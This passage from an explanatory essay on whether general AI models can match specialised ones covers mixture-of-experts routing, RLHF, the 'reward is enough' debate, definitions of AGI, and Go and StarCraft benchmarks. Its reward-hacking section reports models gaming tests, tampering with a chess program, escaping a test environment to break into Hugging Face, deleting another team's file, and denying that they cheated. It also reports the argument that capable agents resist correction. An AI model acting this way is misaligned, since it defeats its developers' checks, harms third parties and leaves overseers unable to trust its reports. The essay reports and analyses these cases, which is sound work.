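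Learned routing seems to work better than fixed rules. Shukor and colleagues found that it consistently beat a design that assigned experts to text or images beforehand. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of experts predicted text and generated images better than either an ordinary transformer or one with largely separate weights for text and images. All three models used the same amount of computation, but the mixture of experts had more weights in total, which probably explains part of its advantage. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that a mixture of experts with 1.5 billion active weights beat an ordinary transformer with 3.5 billion. The mixture reserved one expert for text and one for images, and its router chose among the rest.

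Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise by type of data. In Tong and colleagues' model, most experts came to handle mainly text, and experts for images or for both were more common in the later layers. The model used largely the same experts to describe images as to generate them. Shukor and colleagues also found specialisation, mostly in the first and last layers. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such division, and think this is why the data types still competed for capacity in their models. Their experts may have had less room to specialise because the router had only 16 to choose from in each layer, compared with 256 in Tong and colleagues' model.

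## Can one training objective stand in for many?

Gato learned 604 tasks from one loss, but its developers had to choose every task and collect recordings of it. Language models get a variety of tasks with less of this work. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token of text that people mostly wrote for other purposes. That text includes translations, proofs, computer programs and records of games.

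### Why predicting text teaches skills

Suppose the text reads "Each ticket costs 17 pounds, so three tickets cost", and the next token is "51". A network that has learned only that a number comes next might spread its probability evenly over 100 numbers. Its loss on this token would be −log 0.01, or 4.6. A network that can multiply might give "51" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that let the network multiply, although nobody set multiplication as a task.

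The pressure to learn rare skills is weak, though. If one token in 10,000 depends on multiplication, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by only 0.00045, while learning ordinary grammar lowers it far more. This may be one reason larger networks, which have spare weights, learn more rare skills.

The loss also measures how well the network predicts what people wrote, whether or not they were right. In the record of a Go game between beginners, the best prediction is often a bad move. AlphaZero's loss pushed its network towards stronger play, but a text-prediction loss doesn't push a network to play better than the people in its data.

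*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network can learn many tasks by learning to predict text. A network for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general network has to estimate p(output | input, task), because someone might want the same English sentence translated or summarised. Ordinary text can specify the task without a separate label, as when "translate to french" comes before an English sentence and its French version.

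The loss on that sequence is the sum of the losses on all its tokens, while a translation system's loss includes only those on the French tokens. A network that predicts every token as well as possible also predicts the French tokens as well as possible, so the best solution for the broad objective is also best for the narrow one. This holds only if the network is large enough and training gets close to the best solution. In small preliminary tests, Radford and colleagues found that large enough networks did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than networks trained directly on the answers.

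Radford and colleagues' alternative was to keep designing tasks by hand, but they suspected that a general system would need hundreds or thousands of pairs of datasets and objectives. The two most ambitious multi-task projects in language processing had combined 10 and 17 pairs.

GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, learned from about 8 million web documents. Some happened to contain translations, such as a French quotation followed by its meaning in English. GPT-2 then answered questions about a passage without training on that task. It scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, which matched or beat three of four earlier systems trained on more than 127,000 examples.

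Another test was to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 53 per cent right, and most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Ruling out very common words such as "the" raised the score to 63 per cent. So GPT-2 could often follow the passage even when it missed the requirement that the word come last.

### In-context learning

Examples in the input can show a model what kind of answer a test requires. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. On the same last-word test, GPT-3 got 76 per cent right without examples. With the same weights, it got 86 per cent right when the input began with several passages whose last word had been filled in.

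The network still computes a single function, but the examples are part of that function's input. Consider a formula that takes two examples, x₁ → y₁ and x₂ → y₂, and a new number x:

y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)(x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

Given 3 → 7, 5 → 11 and x = 8, the formula returns 17, which continues the rule "double and add one". Given 3 → 9, 5 → 15 and x = 8, it returns 24, which continues the rule "multiply by three". The formula has no adjustable weights, yet it works out any straight-line rule from two examples.

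Language models learn to do this for a much wider range of patterns, because ordinary documents are full of patterns that the reader has to pick up along the way, such as how a character speaks or how a table is laid out. A network that detects these patterns predicts the rest of the document better.

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can take on a new task without redesign or retraining, because a user can describe the task to it. The weights still limit which tasks the model can take on. Given 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and x = 3, the formula above returns 7 instead of the square, 9, because it can only continue straight lines.

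### The later stages of training

A pre-trained model continues text, whether or not the continuation is helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since many web pages contain lists of them. Developers therefore train it further to be helpful.

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. The model still predicts tokens, but usually only the answer tokens count towards the loss.

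In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the other r₂, the loss is −log(1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))). Scores of 2 and 1 correspond to a predicted 73 per cent chance that people prefer the first answer, and a loss of 0.31. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

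Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used these stages in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from their 1.3-billion-weight model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The smaller model's training objective was closer to what users wanted, although the model had not acquired more skills than GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues' full objective again combines several objectives. It rewards answers with high scores, penalises departures from the instruction-tuned model, and rewards accurate prediction of ordinary text. They added the last term because training on preferences had lowered the model's results on some standard language tests. Two coefficients set the balance between the terms, as in any scalarisation. Suppose flattery would raise the reward by 0.5 and shift the model's probabilities by 2 on the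 scale of the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, which is less than the gain in reward, so flattery improves the combined score. Raising the coefficient to 0.5 makes the penalty 1, which outweighs the gain.

The reward model's score also combines objectives, because raters want answers to be helpful, true and harmless. When someone asks how to make a poison, a more helpful answer is also more harmful. A larger network cannot remove this conflict, because both objectives apply to the same answer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the result of such training as a blend of partly conflicting objectives.

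A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can reward a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests. DeepMind's AlphaProof, an early example, learned to write proofs in a language that a computer can verify. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error. Because the reward depends on whether a proof works and not on whether it resembles a person's, the system can discover methods that its human examples lack. But a proof checker cannot judge essays, so a general model still needs several kinds of reward.

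### Is one reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the most ambitious case for a single objective, proposing that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce general intelligence.

A designer can always train an ability by rewarding it directly, for example with a point for each correctly named photo. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that many abilities will arise because they help an agent earn some simple reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the final result of each Go game, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had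 treated as separate problems and struggled to combine.

The argument works only if the environment demands a wide range of abilities, the agent that earns the most reward has those abilities, and a learning algorithm can find such an agent in practice.

The range of abilities a system learns comes from its environment rather than its reward, just as a language model's range of abilities comes from its training text. The natural world requires many more abilities than Go does; AlphaZero, for example, never learned to recognise a dog because no Go position requires it.

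The best agent has the abilities its environment demands, almost by definition. Herbert Roitblat complains in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its supporters argue in a circle. His complaint is fair for this premise, but experiments could show whether or not an algorithm can find such an agent.

The evidence so far is mixed. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. An untrained robot rewarded for collecting pebbles might pick up a few by accident, but it would take a very long time to learn from those rewards how to found a company. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in their 2025 paper that agents like AlphaZero did not progress from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems, and that training on human data supplied the breadth they lacked. The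 general models that followed learned first to predict text and then to maximise rewards.

"Reward is enough" (2021) argues more convincingly that a fixed collection of data is insufficient. For example, recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Trial and error can add new data, such as AlphaProof's 100 million new proofs.

### Can one number represent several goals?

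In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single reward can produce some abilities, including learning and imitation. But they argue that one number cannot adequately represent an agent's conflicting goals, and propose a separate reward for each goal.

Their technical argument starts from the fact that a weighted sum cannot select every point on a Pareto front. But losses can be combined into a single number in other ways. In the earlier example with losses of (0, 4), (4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), no weighted sum selects the balanced pair, but minimising the larger of the two losses does.

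Some strict priorities cannot be represented by a single numerical score. Suppose safety and speed can each take any value from 0 to 1, and any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed. At each level of safety, the score must be higher at full speed than at zero speed, so at least one fraction lies between the two scores. Because safety comes first, the ranges between these scores cannot overlap for different levels of safety. Each level would therefore need its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers from 0 to 1 than there are fractions.

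This proof matters less in practice. If safety and speed both come in whole numbers, and speed only runs from 0 to 999, then 1,000 × safety + speed correctly ranks all outcomes that are known with certainty, by safety first and then by speed. People also rarely want absolute priorities, since a car designed to put the smallest gain in safety above any amount of travel would never drive.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent adapt when its goals change. Suppose one route yields 3 units of food and no water, and another yields 1 unit of food and 4 of water. A hungry agent that weights food at 0.8 and water at 0.2 values the routes at 2.4 and 1.6. When it becomes thirsty and the weights switch, the values become 0.6 and 3.4. An agent that remembers the amounts of food and water can calculate the new values at once, but one that remembers only 2.4 and 1.6 has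 to learn the value of each route again.

This is a good reason to track separate quantities, but an agent with a single reward can do that too, since it also observes food and water. Vamplew and colleagues grant that such an agent might develop this ability by itself, but argue that building it in is more practical.

They find support in biology, since animals balance hunger, thirst, pain and social needs, and no single signal in the brain seems to combine them all. Yet they also describe evolution as optimising one thing, reproductive fitness. If so, a single objective produced general intelligence, but the resulting animals pursue many goals, and reproduction may not be among them. This supports the 2021 hypothesis as an explanation of where intelligence comes from, but is evidence against its description of an intelligent agent as pursuing a single goal.

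Their strongest argument is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. With separate objectives, people could see which trade-off an agent had made and adjust it, or the agent could ask a person to decide an unfamiliar one. They admit that this might not be enough to control a superhuman system.

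By 2025, Silver and Sutton had moved some way towards this position. They recommend "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after an agent acts. Someone who only reads a cake recipe can't reward an improvement they don't recognise, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton concede, however, that one fixed reward does not seem to suit an AI that should do whatever its users ask. They suggest a network that takes the user's goal as input and combines suitable signals into a reward. For "improve my fitness", the signals could include heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on users' satisfaction would correct the network over time.

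The agent would still maximise one number, but what that number measured would depend on the user. This is close to the separate signals and adjustable trade-offs that Vamplew and colleagues want. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the agent itself should see the separate rewards.

### When the measured objective differs from the intended one

Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that helps someone learn Spanish and receives the person's exam results as its reward. The agent could raise the results by drilling the person on past papers, even if they still couldn't hold a conversation. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

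Maier and colleagues build a general argument on this principle. They start from the claim that a trained model does not fully satisfy even the objective it was given. The squaring network shows the three errors they describe. With one bend, no choice of weights reproduces the curve exactly (approximation error). Examples between 0 and 1 do not determine the output at x = 3 (estimation error). Stopping after one step leaves a loss of 0.10 that further training would remove (optimisation error). They assume that no error is negative, which is not quite right, because stopping early sometimes improves results on new cases. But their conclusion only requires the total to be above zero, and in practice it is.

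They add that the objective differs from what the developer wants, because nobody can write down everything that people value. How much this matters depends on how strongly training optimizes the objective. Suppose an ordinary candidate model scores at most 10, and its score reflects its real value. One candidate in a million exploits a flaw in the scoring and scores 100, although its real value is −10. The highest scorer among ten candidates will almost certainly be a good model, but among ten million it will almost certainly be one that exploits the flaw.

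Maier and colleagues cite mathematical results that make this more precise for particular families of probability distributions. If very large errors in the measure are rarer than very large real improvements, more optimisation keeps helping. If such errors are more common, more optimisation can become useless or harmful. Since developers can't write down the true goal, they can't tell in advance which case applies or when the harm would begin. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They also expect capable agents to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation by stopping training early or restricting model size.

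It is hard to dispute that a measure differs from the goal it stands for, but the argument that this leads to harm by default is weaker. Not knowing how errors are distributed does not show that large ones are common. Developers also revise their measures, as Cursor did after Composer learned to make invalid requests. Silver and Sutton rely on this kind of correction, though they say it guarantees nothing. It also works only if someone notices the problem. Developers who can't tell where the harm begins wouldn't know where to set the proposed limit.

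Exploiting a flawed measure is known as reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Maier and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race, and language models that tampered with a chess program when they were losing. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

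Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with figures that InternetUA reports from the same test.

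| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Every developer has to train on imperfect measures, yet the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. An imperfect objective therefore does not by itself determine how often a model will cheat. The test does not show what causes the differences, and it cannot show whether more optimisation would eventually make the best models worse.

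Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A model's low cheating rate when it works alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how it behaves in a team.

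## What would count as general intelligence?

Whether text prediction and rewards have already produced general intelligence depends on what the term means. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might already be here or close. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, then posted that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

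Researchers disagree about whether existing AI systems count as AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who judges by breadth of skills and thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another researcher, judges by how efficiently a system learns. He thinks AGI has not arrived, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

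Both ideas are as old as the term "AGI". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable almost anywhere that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as the title for a book. The book's description of AGI included learning to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created.

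### Performance in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a guessing contest. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so every extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

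Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits and weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A simple learner that earns nothing in the 10-bit environment but half the reward in each of the other two scores about 0.078, which is 80 times as much.

Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low on their measure of intelligence because it can only play chess. They compare it with a basic program that records which actions earned rewards after each observation, usually repeats the best one and sometimes tries another at random. That program would play terrible chess, but it would score higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

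Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule "double the position", which gives 10 next. They also fit a much longer formula that gives 58, but few people would predict 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments but rejects this preference for simplicity as a basis for the definition.

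The formula also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore look for an approximation that could serve as a practical test. K depends on the programming language too. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable languages, but even 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

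### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He imagines a program that stores situations with good responses to them, and handles each new situation by using the response stored for the most similar one. With enough data, it could master any video game but would have almost no ability to generalise.

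Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks. His formula, for a fixed standard of skill on each task, is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)].

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value people place on solving it.
- C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such courses, so a system that often fails to reach the level scores less.
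- GD is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that is still missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that handles the training cases perfectly.
- P is the share of the solution that the system's starting knowledge supplies.
- E is the relevant new information the system receives during training, on the same scale as P.

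Suppose two systems both start with P = 0.2 and reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.5. If one needs E = 0.3 and the other E = 0.8, the fraction is 1 for the faster learner and 0.5 for the slower one. Like K, these quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

By this standard, playing Go well is evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game, but much weaker evidence in a machine. Chollet separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. AlphaZero's training algorithm is the system and its Go network is the program, so the network has no intelligence score of its own.

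The algorithm has a low score because it needed 21 million games of Go, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish fewer than 200,000. Self-play also gave it practice on positions much like those in later matches, so winning required little generalisation.

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test the ability to learn something new from very few examples. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that every enclosed area becomes yellow. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to construct the second, including working out its size. They have three attempts, and there is no partial credit.

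The original version had 400 training puzzles and 600 test puzzles, 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. The small number of examples limits how much a system can gain from practice. To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the puzzles rely only on ideas that Chollet believes people have from birth or soon after, such as objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, so language and schooling should not help.

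But an ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, which reflects efficiency only indirectly, and only if the test-takers start with similar knowledge. Chollet warned against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. Language models have trained on far more text than anyone could read, possibly including many similar puzzles. The best ones now solve most puzzles in ARC's second version. This is good evidence that they can handle unfamiliar puzzles, but not that they learn as efficiently as people.

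*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that ARC may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet did not present his definition as the only correct one.

### The range of human abilities

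Other definitions use people as the standard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate a system's performance separately from its generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out their levels of performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Similar to an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
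| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every person |

A system at any level can be narrow or general. A table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), based on this framework, lists AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and AlphaZero as narrow but superhuman. The chatbots of 2024 ranked only as "emerging AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that a system need not be simply narrow or general, and propose five levels of generality.

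*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more specifically, as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and scores each out of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
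| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores show how uneven the models were, but they are more than a year old. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to form new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe weakness should lower the total more than it would in an ordinary average. With a geometric mean, for instance, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would reduce its total to zero.

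Burnell and colleagues propose a different list of ten abilities, including attention, awareness of one's own thinking, and social understanding. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the share of people each system beats on each ability. They want to keep the test questions private and have an independent party check the results.

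The two groups differ over tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search engine or a very long input as a "contortion" that hides a weakness in memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and developers often don't reveal how the parts fit together. They admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

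Legg, who co-wrote both *Levels of AGI* and the 2026 framework, calls a system "Minimal AGI" if it can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task that humans can. He has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

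Hassabis's test is much harder than Legg's standard, since hardly any physicist of 1911 could have passed it. A system could fail it and still be as general as an ordinary person. But passing would be impressive, because the model could not have read the answer and would have to work it out from far less text than today's models use.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the term AGI is a mistake because human intelligence is not general either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising objects. People seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. For example, Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, yet he plays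 far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write.

Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment. In their view, the brain is general because, like a Turing machine, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have very limited time, memory and data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The comparison with a Turing machine is also a weak test of intelligence, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory and a suitable learning program might pass too.

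LeCun's opponents can accept that people are specialised. Legg and Hutter describe the brain as quite specialised, and Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one, and that they can solve packing puzzles in two or three dimensions but not four. Chollet concludes that AGI should mean a human-like range of abilities, while Goldfeder and colleagues think it is misleading to call that range general, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the word "general".

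Their more substantial, practical proposal is for researchers to aim for AI that can learn to beat humans at anything important people do, and can also do useful things people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This avoids testing it on an endless list of existing skills, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, also finds the term AGI unhelpful, but for a different reason. A system could threaten national security while being unable to fold clothes, so the paper recommends watching for particular dangerous abilities, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks.

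### Three cases

The definitions give very different results for AlphaZero's Go network, AlphaZero's training algorithm, and a current language model that can search the web and run programs.

| Definition | Go network | Training algorithm | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Very low | Unclear, because it needs the rules in advance | Probably much higher, but nobody can compute it |
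| Chollet | No score, because it does not learn | Low, because it needs millions of games | Disputed, because it learns new tasks quickly but only after vast training |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman but narrow | No level, because it performs no task itself | General, at a level that depends on the tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 57 for GPT-5 in 2025, with no credit for using search as memory |
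| Legg's Minimal AGI | No | No | Disputed, because one missing ability could rule it out |
| Hassabis's 1911 test | No | No | Untested, because current models have read about relativity |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | No, because it does not learn | Only for board games | Partly, because it can learn some tasks but not others |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three properties as one: having many skills, being able to learn new ones, and doing everything with a single set of weights. The Go network uses a single set of weights but has one skill and cannot learn another. The training algorithm can learn chess or shogi, but it produces a new network for each game. A language model has a very wide range of skills, but so far it can learn only some new ones from its input.

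None of these definitions requires a single set of weights. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) said that one AI system could write a bedtime story and another could beat anyone at Go, but no system could do both. A language model that calls a Go program can do both, even if it plays Go badly using only its own weights. Burnell and colleagues would count this as an ability of the whole system, and point out that the human brain also has specialised parts.

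So the Go network's failure to recognise a photo shows that this network is narrow. It is not evidence that the same training method could never produce a general network, or that a system containing the Go network could not be general. Sharing weights can still matter, because it lets one skill help with another. A language model can pass on the Go program's best move but cannot use what the Go network has learned to explain the move or solve a different problem.

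## How far have general models caught up with specialised ones?

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts Go skill into a language model's weights instead of giving the model a separate Go program to consult. The resulting model, LoGos, reads a Go game as text, discusses the position and chooses a move. It still solves mathematics and programming problems.

### A language model that plays Go

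Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. To make the training data, they ran KataGo on over 10 million Go positions from games between strong players. For each position, KataGo listed its ten best moves, how play might continue after each, and the chance of winning. A fixed template turned these lists into short written analyses that begin with whose turn it is, compare several moves, and end with a choice. The training data also included 100,000 commentaries on Go positions and worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

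In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own analysis of a position and received a reward based on where KataGo ranked the move it chose. The reward was up to 1 for KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for its second or third, up to 0.6 for its fourth to tenth, and 0.1 for any other move if the answer had the right format. A poor estimate of the chance of winning reduced the reward by up to 0.1.

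The test used 1,000 positions from games by players of many levels. A move counted as correct if it was among KataGo's candidates. The table also includes versions of KataGo that learned to imitate people of a given rank.

| Network | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Imitator of beginners | 67.4% |
| Imitator of first-dan amateurs | 79.7% |
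| Imitator of top players | 87.8% |
| LoGos, 7 billion weights | 88.1% |
| LoGos, 32 billion weights | 88.6% |

The 0.8-point gap between LoGos and the imitator of top players is within the chance error for 1,000 positions, so the two are effectively level. The test is lenient, since a position can have as many as ten correct answers and even the imitator of beginners gets two-thirds of the positions right. It also favours LoGos, which was trained to pick KataGo's candidates, while the imitators were trained to play like people. LoGos probably chooses moves about as well as a strong human player, who is much weaker than KataGo. The three general models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

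Learning Go did little harm to the model's other skills, and there was no clear sign that it improved them. Ma and colleagues varied the amount of Go data from zero to 10 million examples while keeping the reasoning data fixed. Accuracy went from 97.0 to 97.4 per cent on a standard set of mathematics problems, from 73.2 to 72.9 on competition problems, and from 61.9 to 60.6 on graduate-level science questions. Keeping general examples in the training mixture is also how replay counters forgetting.

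When Ma and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning them on Go examples, the models improved but never played as well as the model trained to imitate beginners. These runs lasted only about 1,000 training steps and had no search to suggest better moves, whereas AlphaZero used search and learned from 21 million games, so they don't rule out a language model learning Go by trial and error.

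The form of the examples also mattered. When they contained only moves instead of the written analyses, the 7-billion-weight model stayed below 50 per cent even after reinforcement learning.

LoGos had a second problem in long games. At first it received only a list of moves and had to infer the position of every stone, and its accuracy fell as the list grew. Ma and colleagues then added a diagram of the board, a 19 by 19 grid with 1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for an empty point. Accuracy then stayed high even after 200 moves. AlphaZero's network had received the position in a similar form from the start.

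LoGos's explanations were less reliable than its moves. Strong amateurs checked 226 of its answers and judged 218 of the moves correct. For those 218 moves, 121 explanations were right, 60 were too vague to judge and 37 were wrong. Go has more than 600 technical terms, and LoGos sometimes misused them. The wrong explanations for correct moves also suggest that the model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its move.

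### General models that write the specialist

A general model can also write a specialised program without any change to its weights. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests this with StarCraft: Brood War, a 1998 strategy game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Each model gets one hour to write a C++ program that plays the game. The model starts with a program that can only collect minerals, three simple example bots, a combat simulator and a map analysis tool. It can play practice games and read reports on them, but it has no internet access.

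GPT-6 Astra, the top model, won only 7 per cent of its games against the three strongest human-written bots. Each model wrote five programs, and each program played each opponent 18 times, so GPT-6 Astra won about 19 of 270 games. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each won between 37 and 39 per cent of their games against all 13 opponents, including the three example bots.

An hour is very little time compared with what people have spent on the best StarCraft bots. McPheeters (2026) notes in *StarSkirmish Bench*, an account of the test's first version, that leading models now benefit from working longer, and plans tests that allow it. However, human-written bots face harder conditions in real tournaments than on the test's three small maps.

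The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra started playing them early in the hour, while its program was still losing. Some weaker models rarely or never played them. This is only a correlation across nine models, and Claude Fable 5.1 did fairly well while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

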